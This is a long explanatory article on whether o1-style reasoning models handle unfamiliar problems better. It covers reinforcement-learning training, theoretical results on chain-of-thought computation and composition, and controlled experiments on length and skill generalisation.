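# Do o1-style reasoning models handle unusual problems better?

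## What o1-style models do and what counts as an unusual problem

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models score far higher than earlier models on exams in mathematics, programming and science. But exam problems are similar from year to year, and at least some developers train their models on large sets of similar problems. High scores therefore don't show whether a long chain of thought helps with problems unlike those in training or mainly with similar ones.

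### From prompted steps to trained deliberation

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token gets roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that answers a hard question immediately can do little computation first. Writing a chain of thought, the intermediate text before an answer, lets the model do more, because each step becomes input to the next.

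Well before o1, users could get a standard model (one without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o) to produce a chain of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt or adding "Let's think step by step". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as a specialised extension of this technique. But a prompted model produces the kind of working found in its training text, whether or not that kind tends to lead to correct answers. Developers also trained models on good solutions written by people, but this is slow, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, argue that it limits a model to the level of its human examples.

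Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models, replaces the examples with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The program compares a mathematical answer with a known one, or runs code against tests. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases its reward on people's preferences between answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the newer method as an improvement because it doesn't need these judgements. According to *The Past Is Not Past* (2026), the newer method had become the dominant approach by 2026.

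*DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for such training, writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* the model's whole response and π<sub>θ</sub> the model in training. The reward *r* is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term, weighted by β, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The reward doesn't depend on the intermediate steps, so a response that happens to reach the right number through a bad argument gets the same 1 as a sound derivation. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains the hope that trial and reward will teach useful intermediate steps anyway.

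The fullest public account of the procedure concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues started from a base model, meaning the model as it stands before any reasoning training, and gave it no human solutions to copy. They required only that it put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and each earned reward for a correct answer and for the right format. The algorithm then scored each response against the other responses to the same question:

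$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training moves the model towards the right ones. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the question about how to solve it. This kind of training therefore depends on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

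Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and they increasingly contained re-checking, alternative approaches and the word "wait", although the team had not written instructions to do any of this.

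### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI disclosed much less about how it trained o1. The launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), attributes o1's abilities to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" through which the model learns to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one fails. The o1 system card (OpenAI, December 2024), a safety document, names the training data only by category: public datasets, non-public material from partners, such as paywalled archives, and custom datasets built in-house. Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, described a "completely new optimization algorithm" and a dataset tailored to o1, according to Digital Trends, which cited The Verge.

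OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training details, as *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* noted at the time. Its launch post also does not explain how it computed the reward. Outsiders inferred some of what was missing. *o1 a technical primer*, for instance, concludes that o1 learned to search within its own chain of thought rather than running a separate search program over possible solutions. This fits what DeepSeek later published about its own model, but it is still an inference.

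OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought, so users see only a summary written by a model. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor a chain of thought that had not been trained to look acceptable. This limits outside researchers considerably, since they can test o1's answers but cannot read the reasoning behind them.

The launch result that drew the most attention came from the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, or 1.8 of 15. With a single sample per problem, o1 solved 74%, or 11.1 of 15, and OpenAI reported higher scores with many samples. However, OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking time, and the model available to the public that day, o1-preview, scored 44.6%, according to the launch post's appendix. The appendix also lists a single-sample score of 9.3% for GPT-4o.

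OpenAI also reported that accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning and with test-time compute, the computation the model spends on answering. Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in accuracy require multiplying the computation each time. Competition mathematics has plentiful practice material and answers that a program can check, and the charts don't show how accuracy would change with more computation on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

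### From o1 to adjustable effort

OpenAI followed o1 with o3 in 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* says, in almost the same words as before, that the models were trained with reinforcement learning to use a long internal chain of thought and try different strategies. Over the next year or so, the boundary between reasoning models and standard ones changed. Developers can now set a model's reasoning effort, which makes the same model think for a shorter or longer time. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a page of developer documentation, GPT-5.1 was the first OpenAI reasoning model that let developers switch reasoning off, and it leaves reasoning off by default.

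By November 2026, OpenAI's developer guide listed seven reasoning effort settings, from "none" to "max", and gave a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for the hidden reasoning. The setting only loosely controls how much a model reasons, because at any setting the model uses fewer tokens on tasks it treats as simple. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "none" as available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol don't support it either. Outside researchers can therefore compare OpenAI's strongest model at higher and lower levels of reasoning, but can't test it with reasoning turned off.

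### Five ways for a problem to be unusual

A problem is out-of-distribution for a model when it differs systematically from the model's training data. A new problem doesn't necessarily qualify. Next year's AIME will contain 15 problems that nobody has seen, but they will closely resemble those of the last forty years. Difficulty is also a separate property, since AIME problems are hard but familiar in type, while a child can solve some puzzles that resemble nothing in a textbook. OpenAI used the term when it launched o1, writing that reasoning about safety rules holds up better in out-of-distribution scenarios.

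The word covers at least five kinds of difference, which a very easy puzzle about height can illustrate.

| Change | The puzzle | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Clara. Who is tallest? | Anna |
| Altered wording | Clara, who owns two cats, is shorter than Ben. Ben is not as tall as Anna. Who is tallest? | Anna |
| Greater length | The same question about forty people, with thirty-nine comparisons in shuffled order. | The person at the top of the chain |
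| New combination of known skills | Anna is 10 cm taller than Ben, and Ben is 5 cm taller than Clara. Clara stands on a 20 cm box, the others on the floor. Whose head is highest? | Clara |
| New rules | Treat a comparison as reversed whenever it begins with a vowel. Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Clara. Who is tallest? | Ben |
| New subject | A vein of volcanic rock cuts through sandstone. The sandstone lies on shale, and the layers have never overturned. Which rock is oldest? | The shale |

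A failure means something different in each row. The cats and the rephrasing don't change the logic, so a model that fails there was relying on the wording. The forty-person puzzle repeats the same step many times. A model that gets each of 39 steps right 99% of the time will get through all of them only about 68% of the time, so it may fail even if its method is sound. The box puzzle combines ordering and addition, each of which is familiar on its own. The vowel rule makes the answer suggested by thousands of similar puzzles wrong, so the model has to take the method from the prompt. The rocks need the same ordering as the people, but the comparisons depend on the fact that a vein must be younger than the rock it cuts, so a wrong answer may reflect missing knowledge of geology rather than poor reasoning.

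Real tests often mix these kinds of change. The box could also count as a distracting detail, and a long puzzle usually needs new wording as well. Still, a result on one kind of change is weak evidence about another, because a model could ignore the cats correctly and fail the vowel rule every time.

### Why outsiders cannot easily tell what is unusual

Every problem in that table is unusual only relative to some body of training data. Geology textbooks contain many questions about veins and layers, so the "new subject" may not be new to the model. A base model learns from a vast general collection of text, and reasoning training then adds a narrower set of problems, which for DeepSeek-R1-Zero covered mathematics, programming and logic. The rock puzzle would be unusual in the reasoning training data but quite ordinary in the general text.

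Contamination is the presence of test problems, or closely related material, in the training data. In the simplest case, the model has trained on the exact question and its answer, so the test measures recall. Related material can also raise a score, such as a translation of the question, the same question with different numbers, or a forum post that explains the trick to solving it. This material is harder to detect because a search for identical strings would miss it.

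Developers could settle much of this by publishing their data or letting others inspect it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, an audit of what OpenAI disclosed about o3 and o4-mini, gave the company one point out of 20 for its answers about data, for naming its web crawler. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the data, its mix of subjects or whether any outside party had access to it. CRFM's sample of a good answer about data processing includes removing overlap between training and test material, but OpenAI's answer mentioned only "rigorous filtering" for quality and risk. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card again describes the data in general categories.

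A researcher who calls a problem unusual for o1 or its successors is judging what the training data probably contain. Some of these judgements are much safer than others. A puzzle invented after the model's release cannot be in its training data word for word, although similar puzzles may be. If nobody had solved a research problem by then, there was no solution for the data to include. Researchers who want certainty have to train a model on data they control, and that model is usually far smaller than o1.

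### Three possible causes of a gain

Suppose a reasoning model solves the vowel puzzle and a standard model does not. The reasoning model's training might explain the difference, if it taught the model to check each comparison against the rule. The extra computation might also explain it, because thousands of additional tokens mean thousands of additional passes through the network, regardless of the tokens' content. Or the content of the reasoning might matter, because the model writes down that Ben is taller than Anna and later steps build on that line.

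OpenAI's AIME comparison cannot separate these causes because o1 and GPT-4o differ in both their training and how much they write. DeepSeek's comparison is cleaner because it measures one base model before and after training, but training and computation still rose together. At training step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and accuracy and response length both jumped. Length is unlikely to be the only cause, though. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, although they may differ from older models in many other ways.

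A researcher can isolate the effect of training by giving the base model and the trained model the same number of tokens. Setting a reasoning model's effort to "none" is not a substitute, because it removes the long chain of thought but not the effects of training. Even a clear effect of training would need interpretation. Guo and colleagues interpret their result as showing that the base model already had "substantial potential" for reasoning, which training unlocked. If they are right, training may make existing skills more reliable without adding the new ones that some unusual problems require.

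To isolate the effect of computation, researchers have to hold the model fixed and vary how long it thinks, but a longer chain also has different content. They therefore need to test the content separately by deleting, scrambling or falsifying steps while keeping the length the same, and checking whether the answer changes. Reading the chain is not enough, because OpenAI called it an open research question whether chains of thought accurately reflect a model's thinking, and this kind of training never rewarded them for doing so. DeepSeek's experience gives a small hint that a more readable chain is not always more effective. Its first model mixed English and Chinese within a single chain, and when the team added a reward for keeping to one language, the chains became easier to read but performance fell slightly.

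## Theory: why intermediate steps could help on unseen problems

A chain of thought adds no facts beyond the question and what the model learned in training, so it isn't obvious why writing one should improve the answer, especially on a problem unlike those in training. Researchers have offered three explanations: written steps allow longer sequential calculations, they let a model combine pieces it learned separately, or they let it try several approaches and keep the best one. Theorems support the first two, while the third began as a guess about how OpenAI's o3 worked.

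### Serial computation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many operations at once but must finish before the next one starts. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can be done in sequence, each using the result of the one before, however long the question is.

Some problems seem to need more than that. For example, if someone rearranges five numbered cups 200 times, the obvious way to find where cup 3 ends up is to apply the rearrangements in order. A model can do this if it writes down the positions after each rearrangement, because it then only has to read its last line and apply one more. Each line it writes becomes input to the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again for the next step.

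Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that the expressive power a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with *n*, the number of input tokens.

| Steps written | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with many gates working in parallel |
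| About log *n* | At most those solvable with a very small memory, of about log *n* bits |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed set of internal states can do, including tracking the cups |
| Proportional to *n*² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

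The general result behind the table is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

Here CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) steps. If a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve a problem in *t*(*n*) operations, some transformer can solve it in about as many written steps. The right-hand side limits the transformer to problems a computer could solve with about that much memory. Short chains add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which log *n* steps would help. They also note that the very long chains in the last row would probably take too much computation to run on a large model. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought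 inside TC⁰.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a transformer writing *T* steps can reproduce any logic circuit with *T* gates by computing one gate per step and writing down its output. They also assumed that the network rounds every value to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Without written steps, such a network can't even tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of 1s.

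Li and colleagues then trained small networks on the cup problem, posed as combining permutations of five elements. Networks that wrote the steps solved it, while those that didn't mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. To test whether the steps helped only by supplying more information during training, the team trained other networks to predict the same partial results without being able to read them back. Those networks did worse. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Li and colleagues, that a model printing a row of dots instead of its reasoning did no better than one answering immediately. The dots gave the model more passes through the network but no intermediate result to carry from one pass to the next.

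These results depend on their assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. In this form, each attention head weights some tokens equally and ignores the rest, and no token attends to itself. The constructions also need a slightly altered normalisation step and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. The claim that a transformer with growing precision cannot track the cups without written steps depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

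Conjectures in this field can turn out to be false. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported OpenAI's announcement that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a different conjecture that none of these theorems depends on. But such a failure need not matter in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

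The serial argument applies most directly to problems that are unusual because they are long, and even then it depends on the question. In the forty-person height puzzle, a model can find the tallest person by checking the comparisons in parallel, because only that person is never the shorter one. Finding the twentieth tallest seems to require following the comparisons from name to name, so a model without written steps should have trouble as the list grows.

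### Composition

Serial computation explains why a model needs room to work, but not how it would know what to do on a problem it has never seen. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, start from the fact that a document usually covers a few closely related things. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page about a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then rely on two connections it has learned well. In terms of probability, it replaces a direct estimate of *C* given *A* with a sum over an intermediate fact *B*:

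$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

The equation holds only if *B* carries all of *A*'s influence on *C*. Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps help in a simple case, where variables form a line and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. For two variables that never appeared together, their idealised model can only assign equal probability to each possible value, but chaining the neighbouring pairs gives a less biased estimate. They then trained small transformers on samples from networks of 100 linked variables and withheld certain pairs. Letting the transformers write intermediate variables of their own choosing improved their estimates for the withheld pairs, but having them write irrelevant variables did not. The steps also did not help substantially when each training sample included nearly all the variables.

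A counting example shows why composition could matter for unseen problems. Suppose a model knows 10 operations on strings, such as reversing the string or doubling each letter. A chain of four might turn ABCD into DCBA (reverse), then CBA (drop the first letter), then BAC (move the first letter to the end), then BBAACC (double each letter). There are 10⁴ = 10,000 such chains. A model that maps the first string directly to the last has to learn each chain as a separate task, while a model that writes the intermediate strings has to learn only the 10 operations.

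In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate how many complete chains a learner would need to see. With *D* operations and chains of length *T*, their theorem requires about *D* ln(100*DT*) chains chosen at random. For 10 operations and chains of four, that is 83 chains, less than 1% of the total. This is enough because they will almost certainly include every operation in every position. The theorem concerns an idealised learner that has unlimited examples of each training chain and must work out a new chain from a few demonstrations. Real transformers came fairly close to this on one artificial task, where training on about 122 combinations gave over 95% accuracy on roughly 6,400 unseen ones.

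Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that has seen only single steps and never a complete chain. Their main bound is

$$R_{\text{chain}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

*R*<sub>chain</sub> is the model's expected loss on the unseen chain, where loss is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. *R<sub>i</sub>* is its loss on step *i*, *k* is the number of tokens in each step, and *B* is the largest possible loss on one token. The factor in front does not depend on the chain's length, so a model that does well enough on every step must also do well on the whole chain. When the step losses are estimated from *n* training examples per step, the added uncertainty grows only as √(*T*/*n*), because one model learns from the examples of all the steps together.

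However, the bound is quite loose. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the inequality is uninformative unless the step losses add up to less than (log 2)/*k*. With 10 tokens per step and 50 steps, the average loss per step would have to be below about 0.0014, so the model would have to give each correct token a probability of around 99.9%. The theory also requires each written state to contain everything the next step needs. When Liang and colleagues removed details such as the list of remaining operations from a model's working, its accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

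### Search

In the string example, the operations were known. Suppose instead that the model has only the input ABCD and the output BBAACC, and must work out the operations. It could propose a chain of operations, carry it out, compare the result with BBAACC and try again if they differ. More attempts help only if each has some chance of being right. If that chance is 1% and the model always identifies a right answer, at least one of 100 independent attempts will be right about 63% of the time.

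François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, applied this idea to o3 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A preview version of o3 had scored 75.7% on puzzles where GPT-4o reached 5%. In his account, a standard model stores millions of small "programs", or learned procedures, and responds to a prompt by fetching one that fits. This fails on a new task that no stored program fits, because the task requires a new combination of them. Chollet proposed that o3 finds the combination by searching over chains of thought that each work as a program written in ordinary language. A second model would score the candidates and guide the search, perhaps somewhat like DeepMind's AlphaZero exploring possible moves in a board game.

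This was conjecture about an undisclosed system, and Chollet acknowledged that "we can only speculate" about the specifics. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was not the version ARC Prize had tested. o3 used up to tens of millions of tokens per puzzle, which Chollet attributed to a search that explores many paths and backtracks. But ARC Prize's figures allow a simpler explanation. On the same 100 puzzles, o3 made 6 attempts per puzzle in one configuration and 1,024 in the other, and used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. So the tens of millions come from repeating the attempt 1,024 times, which doesn't require a guided search.

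Chollet also thought that o3 relied on human-written chains of thought labelled by experts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero later worked without them or a separate search program, although that doesn't show how o3 worked. The general argument for search doesn't depend on such a program, because a model can search by trying an approach, detecting that it has failed and trying another.

### Errors and unfamiliar steps

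Longer chains also give a model more chances to make a mistake, as in the forty-person puzzle. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it cannot recover from one, it completes 50 steps correctly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If checking its work cuts the error rate to 0.1% per step, that probability rises to about 95%.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
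|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no checking) | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.5% (checking repairs half the errors) | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.1% (checking repairs nine in ten) | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster on a few hard problems, a model will complete more chains than the table shows. But steps can also get harder as the chain grows, and then it will complete fewer. One of Liang and colleagues' models, trained only on single operations, completed 92% of three-step chains. At the same error rate per step, it would have completed about 77% of nine-step chains, but it completed only 22%. One likely reason is that each prompt listed all the operations still to come, so a nine-step prompt was unlike anything in training.

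Composition therefore works only as far as the steps themselves are familiar. A version of Liang and colleagues' theory covers unfamiliar steps by adding a penalty for each step, which grows with the difference between the training examples and the new ones. The range of familiar steps can be surprisingly narrow. In one of Abedsoltan and colleagues' tests, small transformers had to work out which three of ten binary digits determined an answer. They scored 96.2% when two particular digits had never occurred together in training, but 45.6%, about chance, when one digit had never occurred in second place, even though it had appeared in the other places.

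The argument could still apply to some problems with new rules. The vowel puzzle uses an unfamiliar rule, but a model can break it into checking a first letter and reversing a comparison, both of which it has probably done many times. Breaking the rock puzzle into steps doesn't help if the model never learned the geology the puzzle requires.

Checking has the same weakness. A computer program can be tested by running it, but Chollet pointed out that a program in ordinary language needs another model to judge it, and that this judgement might go wrong on unfamiliar material. When one model both solves and checks, it is also likely to make the same mistakes in both steps. If it has misread the vowel rule, it will probably misapply the rule again while checking, and the error rate will hardly fall.

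### What a model could compute and what it learns

If a proof shows that no fixed-depth transformer can solve a problem without written steps, that limit applies however developers train the model, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Proofs that a transformer can solve the problem with written steps are much weaker evidence about real models, because they show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal designed their transformer by hand, including a special mechanism for looking up earlier results, and training might never produce anything similar. Li and colleagues did train their networks, but they wrote out the correct chain of thought for every problem, so the networks only had to imitate a working method.

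Reasoning models usually have to find a method for themselves. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can reinforce only chains that the model happens to write, and it rewards a lucky shortcut as much as a sound procedure. Liang and colleagues' theory covers neither reinforcement learning nor search. Even in much simpler training, whether written steps help can depend on the training data. Prystawski and colleagues trained the same kind of network on samples that grouped variables with little influence on one another. The network could still write any number of intermediate variables, but it had not learned reliable connections to chain together.

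## Experiments with fully known training data

Outsiders can't check whether a problem is new to a commercial model, so some researchers train models on data they made themselves. They can train a small network from scratch, so that they know all of its training data. Or they can train an existing model on something invented, such as an operation with a meaningless name. The existing model is far more capable, but the researchers know only that the invented part is new, because the rest of its training data is usually undisclosed.

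### Letter puzzles and the "mirage"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) report the most negative result, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. To apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, a model writes NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. The models learned by imitating correct chains of thought, without reinforcement learning.

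Two operations make four possible two-step problems. The models got every chain right for the pairs of operations they had trained on. When Zhao and colleagues trained on three of the pairs and tested on the fourth, only 0.01% of chains were right. The intermediate string was always correct, but the answer almost never was. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 made this mistake when the question asked for F1 twice:

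| | Correct chain | Model's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting string | HUSP | HUSP |
| After the first operation | UHFC | UHFC |
| Operation still to apply | F1 | F2 |
| Answer | HUSP | HFCU |

The model wrote F2 as the second operation, as in all its training examples, and then applied F2 correctly. Another test shows why researchers should check the steps as well as the answers. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model trained on F1 then F2 answered every F2-then-F1 problem correctly while getting every intermediate string wrong. When the team instead paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, the order mattered, and accuracy on the swapped order fell to zero.

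Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to the usual length. Models trained only on two-step problems failed on one-step and three-step problems. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question also lowered accuracy, and inserting a meaningless symbol did the most damage. A little extra training repaired some of these failures. A model quickly learned the missing pair when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues regard this training as a patch that slightly widens what is familiar to the model.

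They also support their interpretation with a theorem:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*R*<sub>test</sub> is the expected loss on test problems, R̂<sub>train</sub> is the average loss on *n* training examples, and *B* is the largest possible loss. Δ measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 to 1, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem guarantees that a small difference does little harm, but not that a large difference must do a lot of harm. If the test pair never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the bound allows a loss of 2*B*, twice the maximum. The case for a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

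### Objections to the letter experiments

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to be good evidence about reasoning models. Goedecke also argues that the letter task is computation rather than reasoning, since it has only one procedure to follow. Reasoning models often write "wait" and try something else, but the letter task gives them no chance to do this. Goedecke's third objection is that the study doesn't compare the model with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields.

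A later version of the study partly addresses the point about size. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch. They also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have about 8 and 14 billion parameters. These models scored 8.5% and 0.01% on the missing pair. Both were perfect on two-step problems and at or near zero on one-step and three-step problems. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 training steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples in a single narrow format. That much repetition could remove flexibility that a model had before, so these results are better evidence about narrow training than about what a large model can do with a new problem.

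The training data also lacked variety. In the set with F2-then-F2 missing, F1 always followed an initial F2. After an initial F2, a model could therefore fit the training data perfectly either by reading the second operation from the question or by always applying F1. More varied data can rule out the second method. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports that a small transformer trained on between 30 and 100 chains of five functions then handled 3,125 unseen chains almost perfectly. That transformer also wrote out its steps, so the "mirage" result can't be a general property of small models or of chains of thought.

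### Longer routes on a map

In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) used a navigation game and found that what a model writes in its chain matters too. The model sees a square grid and must list the moves a player should make to reach a treasure without falling into a lake. The team fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 maps from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, again by imitation, and tested it on new maps of those sizes and on maps from 7×7 to 10×10. In the hardest group of larger maps, the treasure was at least six rows or columns from the player, while the greatest distance in training was five.

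The team trained versions of the model to write different kinds of chain. One kind describes each choice in words, and another lists the coordinates of the player, treasure and lakes after each move. A third follows A*, a standard search algorithm, by recording which squares it has explored and which it has still to explore. These are the average scores when the question gave the map as coordinates:

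| Chain before the answer | Familiar sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps with a distant treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Description | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Coordinates and description | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| A* record | 98% | 89% | 74% |

All five versions perform similarly on familiar maps. On distant treasures, describing the moves in words was barely better than answering immediately, but writing down the current position helped a great deal. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that an explicit picture of the map helps the model keep track of its progress. This fits the theoretical condition that each written step must contain the information needed for the next.

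To separate the effect of distance from that of map size, the team placed all the training maps inside 10×10 grids. Models without a chain, or with only a description, scored about 0% on distances longer than those in training. Models with both coordinates and a description scored 55%, or 85% when the training data included every shortest route for the same 1,000 maps.

However, the models were much less accurate on winding routes. With A* records, accuracy on larger maps was 11% when the shortest route needed five turns and 1% when it needed eight. Even on maps of familiar sizes, accuracy was only 10% when the route needed eight turns. Such routes were rare in training. On larger maps where the route required moves in all four directions, training on 1,000 more examples of that kind raised accuracy from 17% to 55%.

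The study also gives some support to the worry about narrow training. A newer model, Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters, solved 78% of the larger maps with a distant treasure before fine-tuning and 61% after learning to write coordinate chains.

### Combining skills under reinforcement learning

Models trained by imitation may be a poor guide to o1-style models, which learn largely from rewards. Sun, Hu and colleagues built *OMEGA*, a 2025 benchmark with 40 generators of mathematical problems, and used it to study reinforcement learning directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 problems per setting, then tested it on harder versions of the same problems, combinations of separately trained skills, and problems that require a different strategy.

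Training on the two lowest levels of difficulty often helped with harder versions of the same problems. On Zebra Logic, a family of logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and reached 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose 31 percentage points at the trained levels but only 8 at harder ones. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% even when training covered the first four.

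Models did worse at combining skills. In one setting, the model practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, and was then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training could improve a single skill a great deal, as when accuracy on rotating polygons rose from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on combined problems typically rose by less than 6 percentage points.

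Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that this happens because the training never rewarded the model for combining anything. They invented 25 string functions with meaningless names and taught them one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using prompts that gave only the functions' names. They tested it on functions it had learned in the first stage but had not seen during reinforcement learning.

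Rewarding a model for correct answers on single functions brought its accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy on three nested functions stayed near zero. Rewarding correct answers on nested pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs had little effect on problems with more than two functions. The gain from rewarding pairs also extended to Countdown, a number game, provided the model had already learned the game's basic skills.

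He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry with operations on lists, trees and other data structures. Training their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on single operations helped it little with sequences of operations, while training on sequences improved both. They trained on sequences of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. Models trained with reinforcement learning held up better on the longer problems than models trained to imitate worked solutions, although accuracy still fell sharply when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to merge.

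Rewarding combinations isn't always enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts didn't improve the model unless it had first imitated some two-part solutions. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. A likely reason is that a model may sometimes solve a two-function problem but fail every attempt at a three-part one, which leaves reinforcement learning no successes to reward.

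### Problems that need a new strategy

The third kind of change in OMEGA leaves the topic familiar but makes the practised method fail. For instance, a model can learn to solve polynomial equations by listing the possible fractional roots and trying each one. The test then includes

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

This equation has no such root. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns it into *t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in *t*⁵. One solution is *t*⁵ = 8, so *x* is about 0.196. Practice at trying fractions doesn't help with finding this substitution.

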